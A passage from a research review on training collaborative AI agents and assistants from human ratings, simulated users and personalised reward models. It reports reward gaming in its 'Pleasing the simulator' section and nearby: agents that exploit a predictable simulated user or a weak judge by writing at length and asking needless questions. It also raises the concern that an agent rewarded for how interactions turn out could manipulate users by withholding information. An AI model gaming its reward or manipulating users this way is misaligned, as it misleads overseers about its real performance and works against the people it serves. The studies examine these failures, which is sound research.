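This reward has the same form as Ng and colleagues' shaping reward, with U as the potential and no discounting. But there is no task reward here, so the agent learns to raise the potential itself. Picking up the tissue roll and dropping it again brings no net gain if U returns to its earlier value, just as riding the bicycle in a full circle brings no net gain.

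The resulting agent succeeded more often with live human partners than one trained only to imitate people, reaching about 92% of the success rate of humans in the same role. An agent trained on hand-written rewards for specific tasks did well on those tasks but struggled to work with people. This is the best evidence that human judgements can improve an agent that works with a person. However, the evidence is about success, because the raters were onlookers who marked progress and the live partners judged whether the agent did what they asked.

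The training also had no live partner. The team replayed a person's recorded instructions while the agent acted freely, so the simulated partner couldn't answer a question or react to a mistake. An agent can learn to follow instructions this way, but not how a person responds when it gives way or takes over, which is much of what a partner would be rating.

### Asking people for their reasons

Explaining a preference may help the reward model assign credit correctly. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated vehicle that drives around obstacles to a goal. They collected 350 comparisons between pairs of recorded drives, along with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Their reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons. They also tried regularisation, a simpler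 method that penalises the reward model for giving large rewards or rewards that jump from one step to the next. The policies then learned from the task reward plus the reward model's output, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2.

| What the reward model learned from, at a weight of 0.2 | Reached the goal | Judges preferred its drives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
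| Comparisons with regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons and reasons with regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The final column comes from three judges who didn't know which policy had produced which drive. Reasons helped a lot when the reward model had no other regularisation, but regularisation alone did at least as well and required no extra work from anyone. With comparisons only, the reward model fitted poorly, and the agent did no better at reaching the goal than one trained on the task reward alone, which reached it 67.5% of the time.

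The judges in this experiment were onlookers and the vehicle had no partner, so nobody could give reasons based on working with it. Reasons could still be more valuable in a collaboration, where "it was in my way" and "it left me all the washing up" require different changes in the agent's behavior.

### Scales, comparisons and real-time feedback

A seven-point rating can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, while a comparison carries at most 1. But part of a rating reflects how that person uses the scale. A comparison avoids this problem but requires a second game. Real-time feedback produces far more data per minute and is easier to link to particular actions. However, giving it distracts the person from the task, and their standards may shift during the game.

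Ji and Chen combined real-time ratings with comparisons. They used recordings from an earlier study in which 50 people watched an agent learn three video games and continuously rated it between −1 and 1. Each person spent five minutes on a bowling game and ten minutes each on a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen noticed that similar-looking clips often had very different ratings. They suspected that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect results.

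Their method therefore compares only ratings given within the same five-second window. Each window contains ten clips, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher rating is preferred, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the rating range, which counts as a tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs guides the agent after the person has left.

With the 15 people who had done best on a test of cognitive skills, this method worked better in all three games than a model that predicts the raw ratings. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen got their best results by letting the 50 reward models vote on each pair, which beat expert-designed rewards in two games. Performance fell when they removed the five-second limit. This drop is better evidence of shifting standards than the clips that looked alike, because the same-looking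 move can be sensible at one point in a game and pointless at another.

Ji and Chen had onlookers judge play rather than teamwork, and did not measure anyone's satisfaction. Their method also discards information that a collaboration may need. Because it compares clips from the same five-second window, it can show that the agent has just blocked its partner, but not that the partner has done all the washing up, which is equally true of every clip in the window.

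### Speaking up or waiting for a prompt

Coroiu and colleagues tested real-time feedback from people who were busy with their own task. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted objects from crates while a robot brought new crates and took the finished ones away. They could answer the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group opened the question whenever they liked, and the other received it after every third crate.

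| | Opened the question themselves | Received prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Answers per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Share of answers that were positive | 78% | 93% |

The prompts brought in more answers without a detectable increase in mental effort, but the answers people volunteered better matched how safe they later said they had felt. This may be because the volunteered answers carried more information. Prompted answers were positive 93% of the time, so each carried at most about 0.37 bits, while volunteered answers were positive 78% of the time and carried up to 0.76 bits each. Multiplied by the number of answers, these limits come to about 3.4 bits per prompted person and 4.0 bits per person who volunteered answers.

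Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on the design of the prompt. The prompt appeared just as the robot had completed a delivery, and the robot always stopped a metre away from people, so the distance was technically always sufficient. A question such as "Has anything about the robot bothered you since the last crate?" might have drawn more complaints. They also excluded four people who gave no feedback. In real use, the designer would have to decide whether giving no feedback means that a person is content.

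These raters were partners, and they judged one aspect of the collaboration. However, Coroiu and colleagues didn't train a robot on the answers.

### Learning from what partners do

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, came closest to learning what partners want from the collaboration itself. Twenty-one people each made three pizzas with a robot arm that handed them ingredients. Before starting, they chose preferences from a list, such as putting the cheese on before the sauce or keeping no more than two ingredients on the shared table. They could press one button to approve of the robot's last action and another to object to it.

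Candon and colleagues also treated the person's own actions as feedback. If someone reaches for the cheese first, the robot should probably hand over the cheese first. Their formula for the probability of a choice extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

P(choice) = e^(β · R(choice)) / Σ e^(β · R(option))

Here β stands for how reliably the person picks the best option, and R includes progress on the pizza and a weighted sum of eight features that describe the preferences. The robot has to estimate the weights.

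| Source of feedback | Error in the estimated weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| The person's own actions | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

Combining the person's actions and button presses gave a smaller error than using either alone, but the overall difference between the three approaches wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07). On conflicts, using only the actions did slightly better than using both. The buttons may have done badly because the method takes approval to mean that the robot's action was better than every alternative, although people may press the button for anything acceptable. With five equally likely actions, that interpretation makes an approval worth 2.3 bits, compared with 0.3 bits for an objection, which rules out only one action. Mistaken approvals could therefore increase the error a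 lot.

The method also assumes that the same weights determine what people do and what they want the robot to do. This assumption is reasonable for the order of ingredients. It would fail for someone who loves cooking and wants the robot to do the dishes, since the robot would see a person who avoids dishes and conclude that it should avoid them too.

During the sessions, the robot acted on the pizza recipe alone, and Candon and colleagues estimated the weights afterward. No participant worked with a robot that had learned their preferences, so the study can't show whether such a robot would have made them more satisfied.

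### Who does which job in an assembly

Such preferences matter in factories, where someone has to decide which parts of an assembly the worker does and which the robot does. In *A reinforcement learning from human feedback based method for task allocation*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) first trained agents to find efficient divisions of the work. They then built a reward model from workers' preferences between actions, using the analytic hierarchy process, a technique that turns judgements of relative importance into weights. For example, if a worker considers fastening screws three times as desirable as fetching parts, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Finally, they adjusted the agents to the workers' preferences while also training them to reproduce what the agents had already learned about efficiency.

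The judgements in this method concern the worker's own job, but they are about individual actions rather than how a finished collaboration went. Wang and colleagues compared the method with alternatives and with versions of it that had parts removed. These tests show whether the method finds the intended divisions of work, but not whether workers like those divisions.

A person can also state a preference directly. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), participants assembled tangram figures with a robot and told it in ordinary language how they wanted to divide the work. They had to give at least one preference before starting and could add another during the task. This approach needs no reward model, but it works only for preferences people can put into words.

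### Preferences that change with the collaboration

All of these methods assume that the agent has to discover a fixed preference. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a two-day workshop with 70 researchers from machine learning and the social sciences, argues that this is a mistake when people and AI systems work together for long periods. In its example, a programmer accepts an assistant's code quickly at first, becomes wary after a few errors, and relaxes again once the assistant has proved reliable. Whether the programmer prefers speed or explanation depends on what has already happened.

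Standard training for language models maximises the average of r(x, y), the rating of an output y for a request x. Chen and colleagues propose maximising a sum over the whole interaction:

E[Σ r(xₜ, human actionₜ, AI actionₜ; history before t)]

Training an agent on the first rating can produce different behavior from training it on the total when an action pleases the partner now but causes trouble later. Suppose an assistant can either guess what a programmer wants or ask a question first. Guessing earns ratings of 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2 over five turns, because the programmer later has to repair a misunderstanding. Asking earns 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5. An agent trained on the first rating learns to guess, although asking earns a higher total (23 against 16).

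This criticism of training on isolated answers is convincing, but it applies less to the game experiments, where people often judge a whole game. The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't provide the reward, and they leave open whether to ask users for it or infer it from their behaviour. Their paper also includes no experiment. Longer interactions make credit assignment harder too, since a single rating of a month of programming would cover thousands of actions, and the programmer would have changed during that month.

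Chen and colleagues discuss an objection that may be more serious, which is that an agent rewarded for how an interaction turns out could learn to influence what the person believes, for example by withholding information. They see this as a reason to study such training carefully, and it is equally a reason not to deploy it until someone has done so.

### How much of the evidence is direct?

A direct test would have partners judge the collaboration, train an agent on their judgements, and then check whether new partners prefer the trained agent to the original. Each experiment above leaves out at least one of these steps. So does an earlier experiment in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (Verma and Acar, 2022), where one volunteer watched two programs shoot at spaceships and pressed a key whenever they cooperated. Feedback during the first 60 of 150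 games nearly doubled the programs' average reward, while feedback during only the first 10 or 20 made no difference.

| Experiment | Who judged | What they judged | Agent trained on the judgements? | Satisfaction of new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Agents Team | Onlookers | Progress on the task | Yes | Partners judged success only |
| Nayak and colleagues | Onlookers | A vehicle's route | Yes | No partners |
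| Ji and Chen | 50 onlookers | Play in three games | Yes | Not measured |
| Verma and Acar | 1 onlooker | Cooperation between programs | Yes | No partners |
| Coroiu and colleagues | 44 partners | The robot's distance | No | Not tested |
| Candon and colleagues | 21 partners | How the team makes a pizza | No | Not tested |

The experiments in this group provide no direct evidence of how an agent learns from its partners' ratings. The four that trained an agent used onlookers as judges, and the two that used partners as judges did not train an agent on their feedback.

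Coroiu and colleagues' review is the most likely place to find evidence that training a robot on its partners' feedback makes them more satisfied. They screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 in which real people's feedback trained a robot and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the person. Five of the 20 measured satisfaction, and four of those five had fewer than 25 participants. They usually used the System Usability Scale, a general questionnaire about how easy a system is to use, but a robot can be easy to use and still leave its partner with the worst jobs. The studies show that researchers can train robots on real people's feedback and measure the effects on those people. They don't show that partners end up happier, because the review records what each study measured but not how much satisfaction rose.

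The missing experiment looks feasible. Strouse and colleagues' participants made about 1,140 judgements between partners in Overcooked, more than ten times as many as Jelley and colleagues' reward model needed. Human judgements of teamwork are noisier than a program's ranking of launch pads, so the experiment could need several times more judgements than that model did. Jelley and colleagues' fine-tuning took some 860,000 decisions, or about a day of play at ten decisions per second, and Strouse and colleagues' participants played about 684,000 steps. Researchers could avoid most of the human playing time by having a program play the partner during fine-tuning and using people only for the ratings and the final test.

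## Can simulated users stand in for real partners?

Developers of language-model assistants already train them with simulated users in place of human partners. The simulated user, usually another language model, writes the user's side of the conversation and often rates the assistant too. Some of the resulting gains also appear in tests with people. But in the most careful comparison so far, an assistant that improved greatly with its simulated user showed no detectable improvement with people.

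### Why assistants train with a stand-in

Chen and colleagues proposed rewarding an assistant for a whole interaction but left open where the reward would come from. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, offer one answer, which is to score each reply by the conversation that follows it. After a candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns. The reward is the average score over several of these imagined conversations:

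reward = E[task success − min(λ · length, 1) + judge's score]

The assistant loses up to 1 point for a long conversation, measured by how much text the user has to read and write. A language model judge rates how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also deletes common words, which the user didn't want. Another reply asks about such details first. A judge that saw only the replies preferred the first one. The second reply scored much higher when the evaluation included two simulated turns of later conversation, because the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

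It would be hard for people to supply this reward, because the method needs several continuations of the same conversation, and someone who has answered a question can't answer it again as if for the first time. Paying people would also be expensive, as it is in games. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on at least 12,800 sessions, which would have cost at least $64,000 at the rate they paid people in their own test.

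### From a vague request to a reward

Sun and colleagues call their method PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation. One of their examples, a bug in a Python library, shows how a session works. It comes from a test after training, but training sessions have the same steps:

1. A language model reduces a detailed bug report to one vague line, which mentions only that removing a column gives a confusing error. On average, this step cuts reports from 194 words to 11.
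2. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano during training, plays the user. It can see the full report and has a preference about questions, such as answering only multiple-choice ones.
3. The agent searches the code, fails to reproduce the error and asks which operations trigger it.
4. The simulated user finds the answer in the full report and passes it on. The agent then writes the correct fix.
5. The simulated user classifies how much effort each question took. Effort is low if the full report contains the answer, medium if the user can only reply "I don't know", and high if the user would have to investigate the code.
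6. The agent receives the sum of three rewards, for the task, the user's effort and the user's preference.

The effort reward is +0.05 if every question was low-effort. Each medium-effort question subtracts 0.1, and each high-effort one subtracts 0.5. The preference reward is +0.05 if the agent fully complied with the user's preferences. Its penalties range from 0.1 for a question that is too long to 1 for asking anything of a user who wants no questions. The session above earns 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.10.

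However, the printed training formula clips totals to the range 0 to 1. The table shows this formula applied to a user who answers only multiple-choice questions.

| Session | Task | Effort | Preference | Total | After the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved after an easy multiple-choice question | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Solved after an easy open question | 1 | +0.05 | −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
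| Failed after an easy multiple-choice question | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Failed after an open question that requires debugging | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.00 | 0 |

If the training code follows the formula, the bonuses add nothing to a perfect solution, and an agent that fails completely gets the same penalty for ten bad questions as for one. The limits matter less when the agent earns partial credit. In the coding part of the training, the agent only had to list the functions that needed changing, and an incomplete list could still earn points.

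### What happens when a reward is missing

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the agent without one or both of the user rewards. These are the results for finding the right functions from vague requests, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
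| No effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| No preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |

Training on the task reward alone raised the task score as much as training on the task, preference and effort rewards together, but the agent became worse at following preferences than it had been before training. Without the preference reward, compliance with a held-out preference that required questions in JSON fell from about 100% to 30%. Without the effort reward, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer.

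The user rewards lowered the task score by half a point here, but on a second task, web research, the full agent scored slightly higher than the task-only one. The user rewards may have made the agent worse at fixing bugs from precise reports. Its success rate there fell from 55.8% to about 53%, though with 100 bugs this could easily be chance.

The penalties and bonuses also affect each other. In a preliminary experiment without either, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 51% were good. A penalty on its own can discourage an agent from asking questions. With only the penalties, the agent asked 0.81 questions per session, of which 90% were good. Adding the bonuses raised this to 1.10, with 93% good.

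The preferences cover only a narrow part of what satisfies a partner. Most concern the number or form of the agent's questions, and the held-out ones include preferences for questions in Italian, in capital letters or with a joke. A program can check these easily, but they have little to do with what partners complained about in earlier experiments, such as the agent taking their targets.

### Rewarding each step of a game

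*CollabBench* (2026) uses simulated partners in Overcooked and in a household game where two players search for objects and put them in the right place. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays partners with different personalities. An anxious partner, for example, might hesitate and send many messages. To create the personalities, the researchers had several language models play with high, medium or low levels of five standard personality traits. They then grouped similar behaviour into profiles and discarded those that a model couldn't act out consistently. Overcooked scores were 23% lower with these partners than with partners controlled by ordinary programs.

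The agent receives an efficiency reward for the whole game and an "affective" reward at every step:

affective reward = valid output (0 or 1) + sent a message (0 or 1) + judge's score (0 to 1)

The judge is a language model that knows the partner's profile and rates each step on qualities such as helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. The researchers added its score to the message reward to discourage frequent but empty messages, but the sum can still favor an empty message over a helpful action. A useless message that the judge scores at 0.1 earns 1.1 points, while a silent but very helpful action scored at 0.9 earns 0.9. Multiplying the two would remove the reward for useless messages, but also for silent help. Currently, the efficiency reward is the main thing that limits unnecessary messages, because each message uses up a turn.

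Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way raised its Overcooked score from about 86 to 101, averaged over the two player positions. In the household game, the number of steps fell from about 87 to 68. Scores for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy rose in both games, but DeepSeek-V3.1 both gave these scores and played the partner. A version trained without the affective reward also became more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone.

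### Charging for the user's effort

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to predict how the user will respond to a draft. If the predicted reply is a complaint, the assistant revises the draft before showing it. The simulated user's actual reaction then serves as the correct answer for each prediction, even for discarded drafts, which a real user would never see.

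The reward is the task score, from 0 to 1, minus a small charge for effort:

R = task score − 0.01 · C

C also runs from 0 to 1. Half of it depends on the number of turns, 40% on the length of the assistant's messages and 10% on the length of the user's. The charge can never exceed 0.01, which looks too small to matter. It matters because of how the training method compares conversations. The assistant tries the same request several times, and each attempt's advantage is

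A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two attempts both solve the problem, with efforts of 0.2 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.998 and 0.994, and their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. These advantages would be almost exactly the same if one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. The effort penalty therefore has little influence when attempts differ in success, but it alone determines the advantages when they don't.

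Removing the penalty raised the task score by 2.5 points in mathematics, 3.4 in coding and 0.1 in writing, where the score measures overlap with a reference document. Each difference is small compared with its margin of error. But conversations became longer, and every writing conversation reached the six-turn limit. Learning to predict replies had a more consistent benefit. With the penalty in place, it raised the score in all three tasks and cut the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

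In mathematics, the simulated user gives the assistant information that a real user often couldn't. The conversation stops once the assistant shows the correct answer, so a further message means its answer was wrong. A real user who needs help with a problem usually doesn't know the solution. Zeng and colleagues haven't tested the assistant with people and call such a study the most important next step.

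### Preferences that change during the conversation

In PPP, the missing details are in the full report from the start, and the agent only has to ask for them. People often decide what they want as they go. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel bookings with four kinds of preference. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1, of the strongest of its five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
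|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unstated | A shoe size that the user forgot to mention | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | An ingredient that the user would rather avoid | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible | A colour that is out of stock, with a second choice | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | A feature the user wants only after hearing of it | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score highest partly because the agent gets some credit even when it doesn't meet them. Triggered preferences are hard because the agent can't uncover them by asking directly and has to mention the feature first. No model met every preference in more than 30% of the scenarios. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

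Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each action didn't reliably help. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of travel tasks, down from 95.7%. The researchers conclude that agents need training for this, not just instructions. But an agent trained on these scenarios could learn to recite every feature of every product, because the simulated user reveals a triggered preference whenever the agent names the right feature.

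*ACCORD* measures whether the final purchase or booking fits the user's preferences. It doesn't measure trust or frustration during the conversation, and the paper says there is no known reliable way to do so at scale. It also warns that better scores may not make real users more satisfied.

### Did people like the trained assistants?

Four of these research teams tested trained assistants with people. One of them, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), also compared simulated users directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

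| Test | People | Compared with | People's opinion | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 201 | The untrained model | Satisfaction 17.6% higher | Better documents by users' own ratings, in 10.4% less time |
| Sun and colleagues | 33, in 300 sessions with three agents | The untrained model | Overall rating of 3.75 against 3.45 | 71% of bugs fixed against 70% |
| *CollabBench* | 15 | The untrained model | Higher on helpfulness, trust and empathy | Fewer steps |
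| *CollabBench* | The same 15 | Training without the affective reward | Higher on helpfulness, trust and empathy | Little difference in steps |
| Suh and colleagues, role-playing simulator | 283 across all comparisons | The untrained model | Preferred in 50.6% of choices | Not measured separately |
| Suh and colleagues, simulator trained on human messages | The same 283 | The untrained model | Preferred in 58.1% of choices | Not measured separately |

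Satisfaction and task results both rose in Wu and colleagues' study and in the first *CollabBench* comparison. Wu and colleagues' participants rated documents they had just helped write, and no independent reader judged the documents, so a pleasant conversation could have raised their ratings. The time saved is harder to explain this way. Training also made the assistant too ready to ask clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions that needed no clarification, it answered directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% before training.

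In the PPP study, people preferred the trained agent although it fixed hardly any more bugs. GPT-5 fixed 85% and got almost the same overall rating, 3.79. This is good evidence that how an agent communicates affects satisfaction separately from its results. But the participants could see the full bug report and the correct solution, so they were playing the role of users rather than depending on the agent. Some complained that the questions were too many or too general, and the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than its untrained version. In simulation, the effort penalty had kept such questions rare.

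The second *CollabBench* comparison is the closest to the experiment missing from the research on partners' ratings. Both agents were trained for efficiency, and one also received an affective reward. People preferred the agent with the affective reward, which was not clearly slower, and described the other as efficient but cold. The comparison involved 15 people, all playing the household game, so it needs repeating on a larger scale. A model made the judgements behind the affective reward, so the result doesn't show that partners' own ratings would work as well.

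### Pleasing the simulator

The main objection to this kind of training is that an agent may learn what pleases one particular simulated user and its judge. Suh and colleagues provide the clearest example. They trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. When that user was a model instructed to play one, the assistant's score from the judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people who compared it with the untrained assistant showed no clear preference. The margin of error for how often they preferred the trained assistant runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so training may have helped slightly, but far less than the 20-point rise in the judges' scores would suggest.

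This seems to conflict with the findings of Wu and colleagues, who also used a role-playing model and a similar writing test. Several differences might explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues started from a larger model and based their reward on measured task success and short conversations as well as a judge's opinion. Their participants rated a finished conversation, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn. Neither study tests the effect of each difference separately.

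Simulated users, played by language models, are easier for an agent to work with than people are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service problems to an agent. The agent solved 63.6% of them with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote very short messages more often (29% of turns, against 1% for GPT-4o) and were polite less often (15% against 49%). They also complained more when something went wrong.

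GPT-5.1's simulated ratings were also too high. Its overall ratings exceeded people's by 18% of the scale, and it greatly overestimated how human the agent seemed and how willing people would be to use it again. An automatic check of the outcome wasn't a good substitute either, since people considered the task a success in 71% of the sessions that the check had marked as failures. A reward based on either signal would often train the agent to do things its users disagree with.

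Agents can also exploit a simulator's habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared training with a very predictable simulated user and with a more varied one. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards but became worse at the actual task. Judges have similar weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained on a small judge's scores learned to write at great length, repeat themselves and ask needless questions. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge.

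### Making the stand-in more realistic

One reply to the objection is to vary the simulated users. Suh and colleagues gave theirs random personas, such as an impatient user, and real opening messages. On a set of real requests, with language models as judges, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 61% of the time, compared with 55% for an assistant trained with plain role-play. The version trained with personas was never tested with people. Sun and colleagues tested their agent with four other simulated users and found similar task scores, but all four were GPT models, like the one used in training, and may behave similarly.

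Simulators can also be based on human data. Suh and colleagues trained one on messages that people had sent to chatbots. The assistant trained with it won 68% of the automatic comparisons and was the only one that people preferred to the untrained model. Using a larger model as the simulator improved this assistant, but did not significantly improve those trained with role-playing simulators, perhaps because a more capable model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

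Training on human data doesn't guarantee a realistic simulator. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, and all four resembled real customers less than the best general models did. One had learned from the same collection of chatbot conversations as Suh and colleagues' simulator. The results probably differ because Suh and colleagues tested ordinary chat and writing, which the collection covers well, while Zhou and colleagues' simulators had to follow detailed instructions about orders and flights. A simulator may need data from the kind of work it will be used for. It also needs data from the kinds of people it will stand in for. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the worst match for speakers of Indian English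 and African American Vernacular English.

Newer methods train the simulator more directly. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds training on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, which raised the simulator's score on one measure of similarity to real users from 73.9 to 80.2. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when a judge can't tell its messages from a real person's. The paper acknowledges that the simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, just as an agent can learn to exploit flaws in a simulated user.

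Tests with people avoid this regress, and they don't have to be large. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Before testing with people, a developer can pair the assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with. When Suh and colleagues did this, the assistant trained with role-play scored 72.9 with the simulator based on human messages, almost ten points below the assistant trained with that simulator. Confirming the difference with people took about 90 participants for each pair of assistants.

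## How can an agent be fitted to one partner instead of the average?

Suppose half of the people who cook with an agent want to make the decisions, and the other half want the agent to make them. They rate three policies on a seven-point scale:

| Policy | Partners who want to lead | Partners who want to follow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the partner | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Always leads | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
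| Leads half of the time | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Training on the average rating produces the agent that leads half of the time, which no partner rates highly. With information about its partner's type, an agent could get a 6 from every partner.

Comparisons don't solve the problem. If people always choose the policy that suits them better, each policy in the table wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same score. If 60% of partners want to lead, the agent learns to follow, and the other 40% get the partner they rate at 1. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) saw both effects in simulations in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An ordinary reward model blended the users' preferences when the groups were balanced and left out the minority's when they weren't. In a maze where users wanted the agent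 to reach different goals, the agent learned to go to a wrong one.

### Sorting partners into types

The simplest remedy assumes that partners come in a few types. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tried this on a job in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Eighteen people first swapped roles with the robot to show it how they would like it to drill. The method then has four steps:

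1. Describe each type by a table of probabilities, such as how often drilling comes straight after placing a screw.
2. Assign each recorded sequence to the table that fits it best, recalculate the tables, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. Try between two and ten types, with a penalty for extra ones.
3. Fit a separate reward function to each type, so that a robot maximising it would act as those people did.
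4. With a new partner, keep a probability for each type, update it as the partner acts, and choose the action with the highest expected reward.

The algorithm found two types of partner. "Safe" partners wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" partners wanted the robot to drill each screw right away. For people left out of the training data, its classification matched an expert's in 96.5% of cases.

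In a second task, the robot held a large box while a person refinished its two sides, and it had to infer which side the person wanted first. Suppose the robot starts by giving each side a 50% chance, and the person steps to the right, which is twice as likely if they want the right side first. The probability of "right" rises to 67%. If turning the box the wrong way wastes ten seconds, turning it to the right now would waste 3.3 seconds on average, so waiting two seconds for a clearer sign is better. In the demonstration, the robot waited after a step to the right, and the person then walked to the left.

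Nikolaidis and colleagues judged their robot by the rewards it had learned rather than by people's opinions of it. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching*, tested a similar idea with 125 people playing Overcooked. They identified strategies in recordings of two people cooking together, trained a policy for each strategy, and combined the policies to match each new partner. Teams with this agent performed better and worked together more fluently than teams with standard reinforcement learning agents.

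### Partners who switch strategy

A partner's type may change halfway through a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) deals with this in an agent called TALENTS. A neural network learns to summarise recorded play by many programs, and a clustering algorithm groups the summaries into strategies. The agent then trains with generated partners from each cluster. During a game with a person, it predicts the partner's next action under every strategy and updates the weight w of each one:

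w′ = w · P(partner's action | strategy)^η

w_new = (1 − α) · w′ / Σw′ + α / K

Here η controls how fast the agent learns, K is the number of strategies, and α is a small share of the total weight that the agent spreads evenly over all of them. The agent acts on the strategy with the largest weight.

The shared part keeps every strategy under consideration. Suppose there are two strategies, η is 1, and each action is five times as likely under the partner's actual strategy as under the other. If the partner switches strategies after 100 actions, an agent without sharing needs 101 more actions to favor the new one. With α = 0.05, it needs three. In a simulation that replaced the partner halfway through the game, the version without sharing never caught up.

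The paper then tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. The 119 participants played a four-minute round with TALENTS and with each of two other agents, and TALENTS scored higher than both. The reported tests show higher ratings for fluency and trust, but only against the agent that had trained on the same programs without learning to recognise strategies. The questionnaire also measured satisfaction, but the paper reports no test of it. TALENTS learned its responses from the task reward, so it adapts to partners' behaviour to raise the score, and any gain in satisfaction is a by-product.

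### Learning a hidden preference

Types are too coarse when preferences vary by degree, as with someone who wants to make most of the decisions but not all. Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, describes each user by a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers:

1. A network called the encoder reads several comparisons that one user has answered and estimates z, along with its uncertainty.
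2. A reward model r(s, z) scores each state s for a user with that z. It predicts the user's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Training adjusts both networks to increase E[log P(answer | z)] − KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)). The first part rises when the model predicts the user's answers well. The second keeps the encoder's estimates, q, close to a fixed distribution, p.
4. The agent trains on r(s, z) with many values of z drawn from p, and it can see the current value.
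5. A new user answers a few comparisons, the encoder estimates their z, and the agent acts on it without further training.

Suppose z is a single number, and the reward is 2z for a game in which the agent follows and −2z for one in which it leads. The model predicts that a user with z = 0.8 has a 96% chance of preferring the agent that follows, and that a user with z = −0.8 has a 4% chance. A model without z would have to predict 50% for both.

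The rewards also need a common scale across users. Comparisons show only which option a user prefers, so the model may learn much larger rewards for one user than for another, and the agent's training then concentrates on the first user. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data, so every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1.

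They also tested the reward model on choices between pieces of text. These are the shares of choices it predicted correctly:

| Users | Ordinary reward model | With z |
|---|---|---|
| Two users who rank four pets differently, all questions | 94.9% | 100% |
| The same users, only questions on which they disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two users, one who values helpfulness and one honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
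| Four users with different values | 53.5% | 61.5% |

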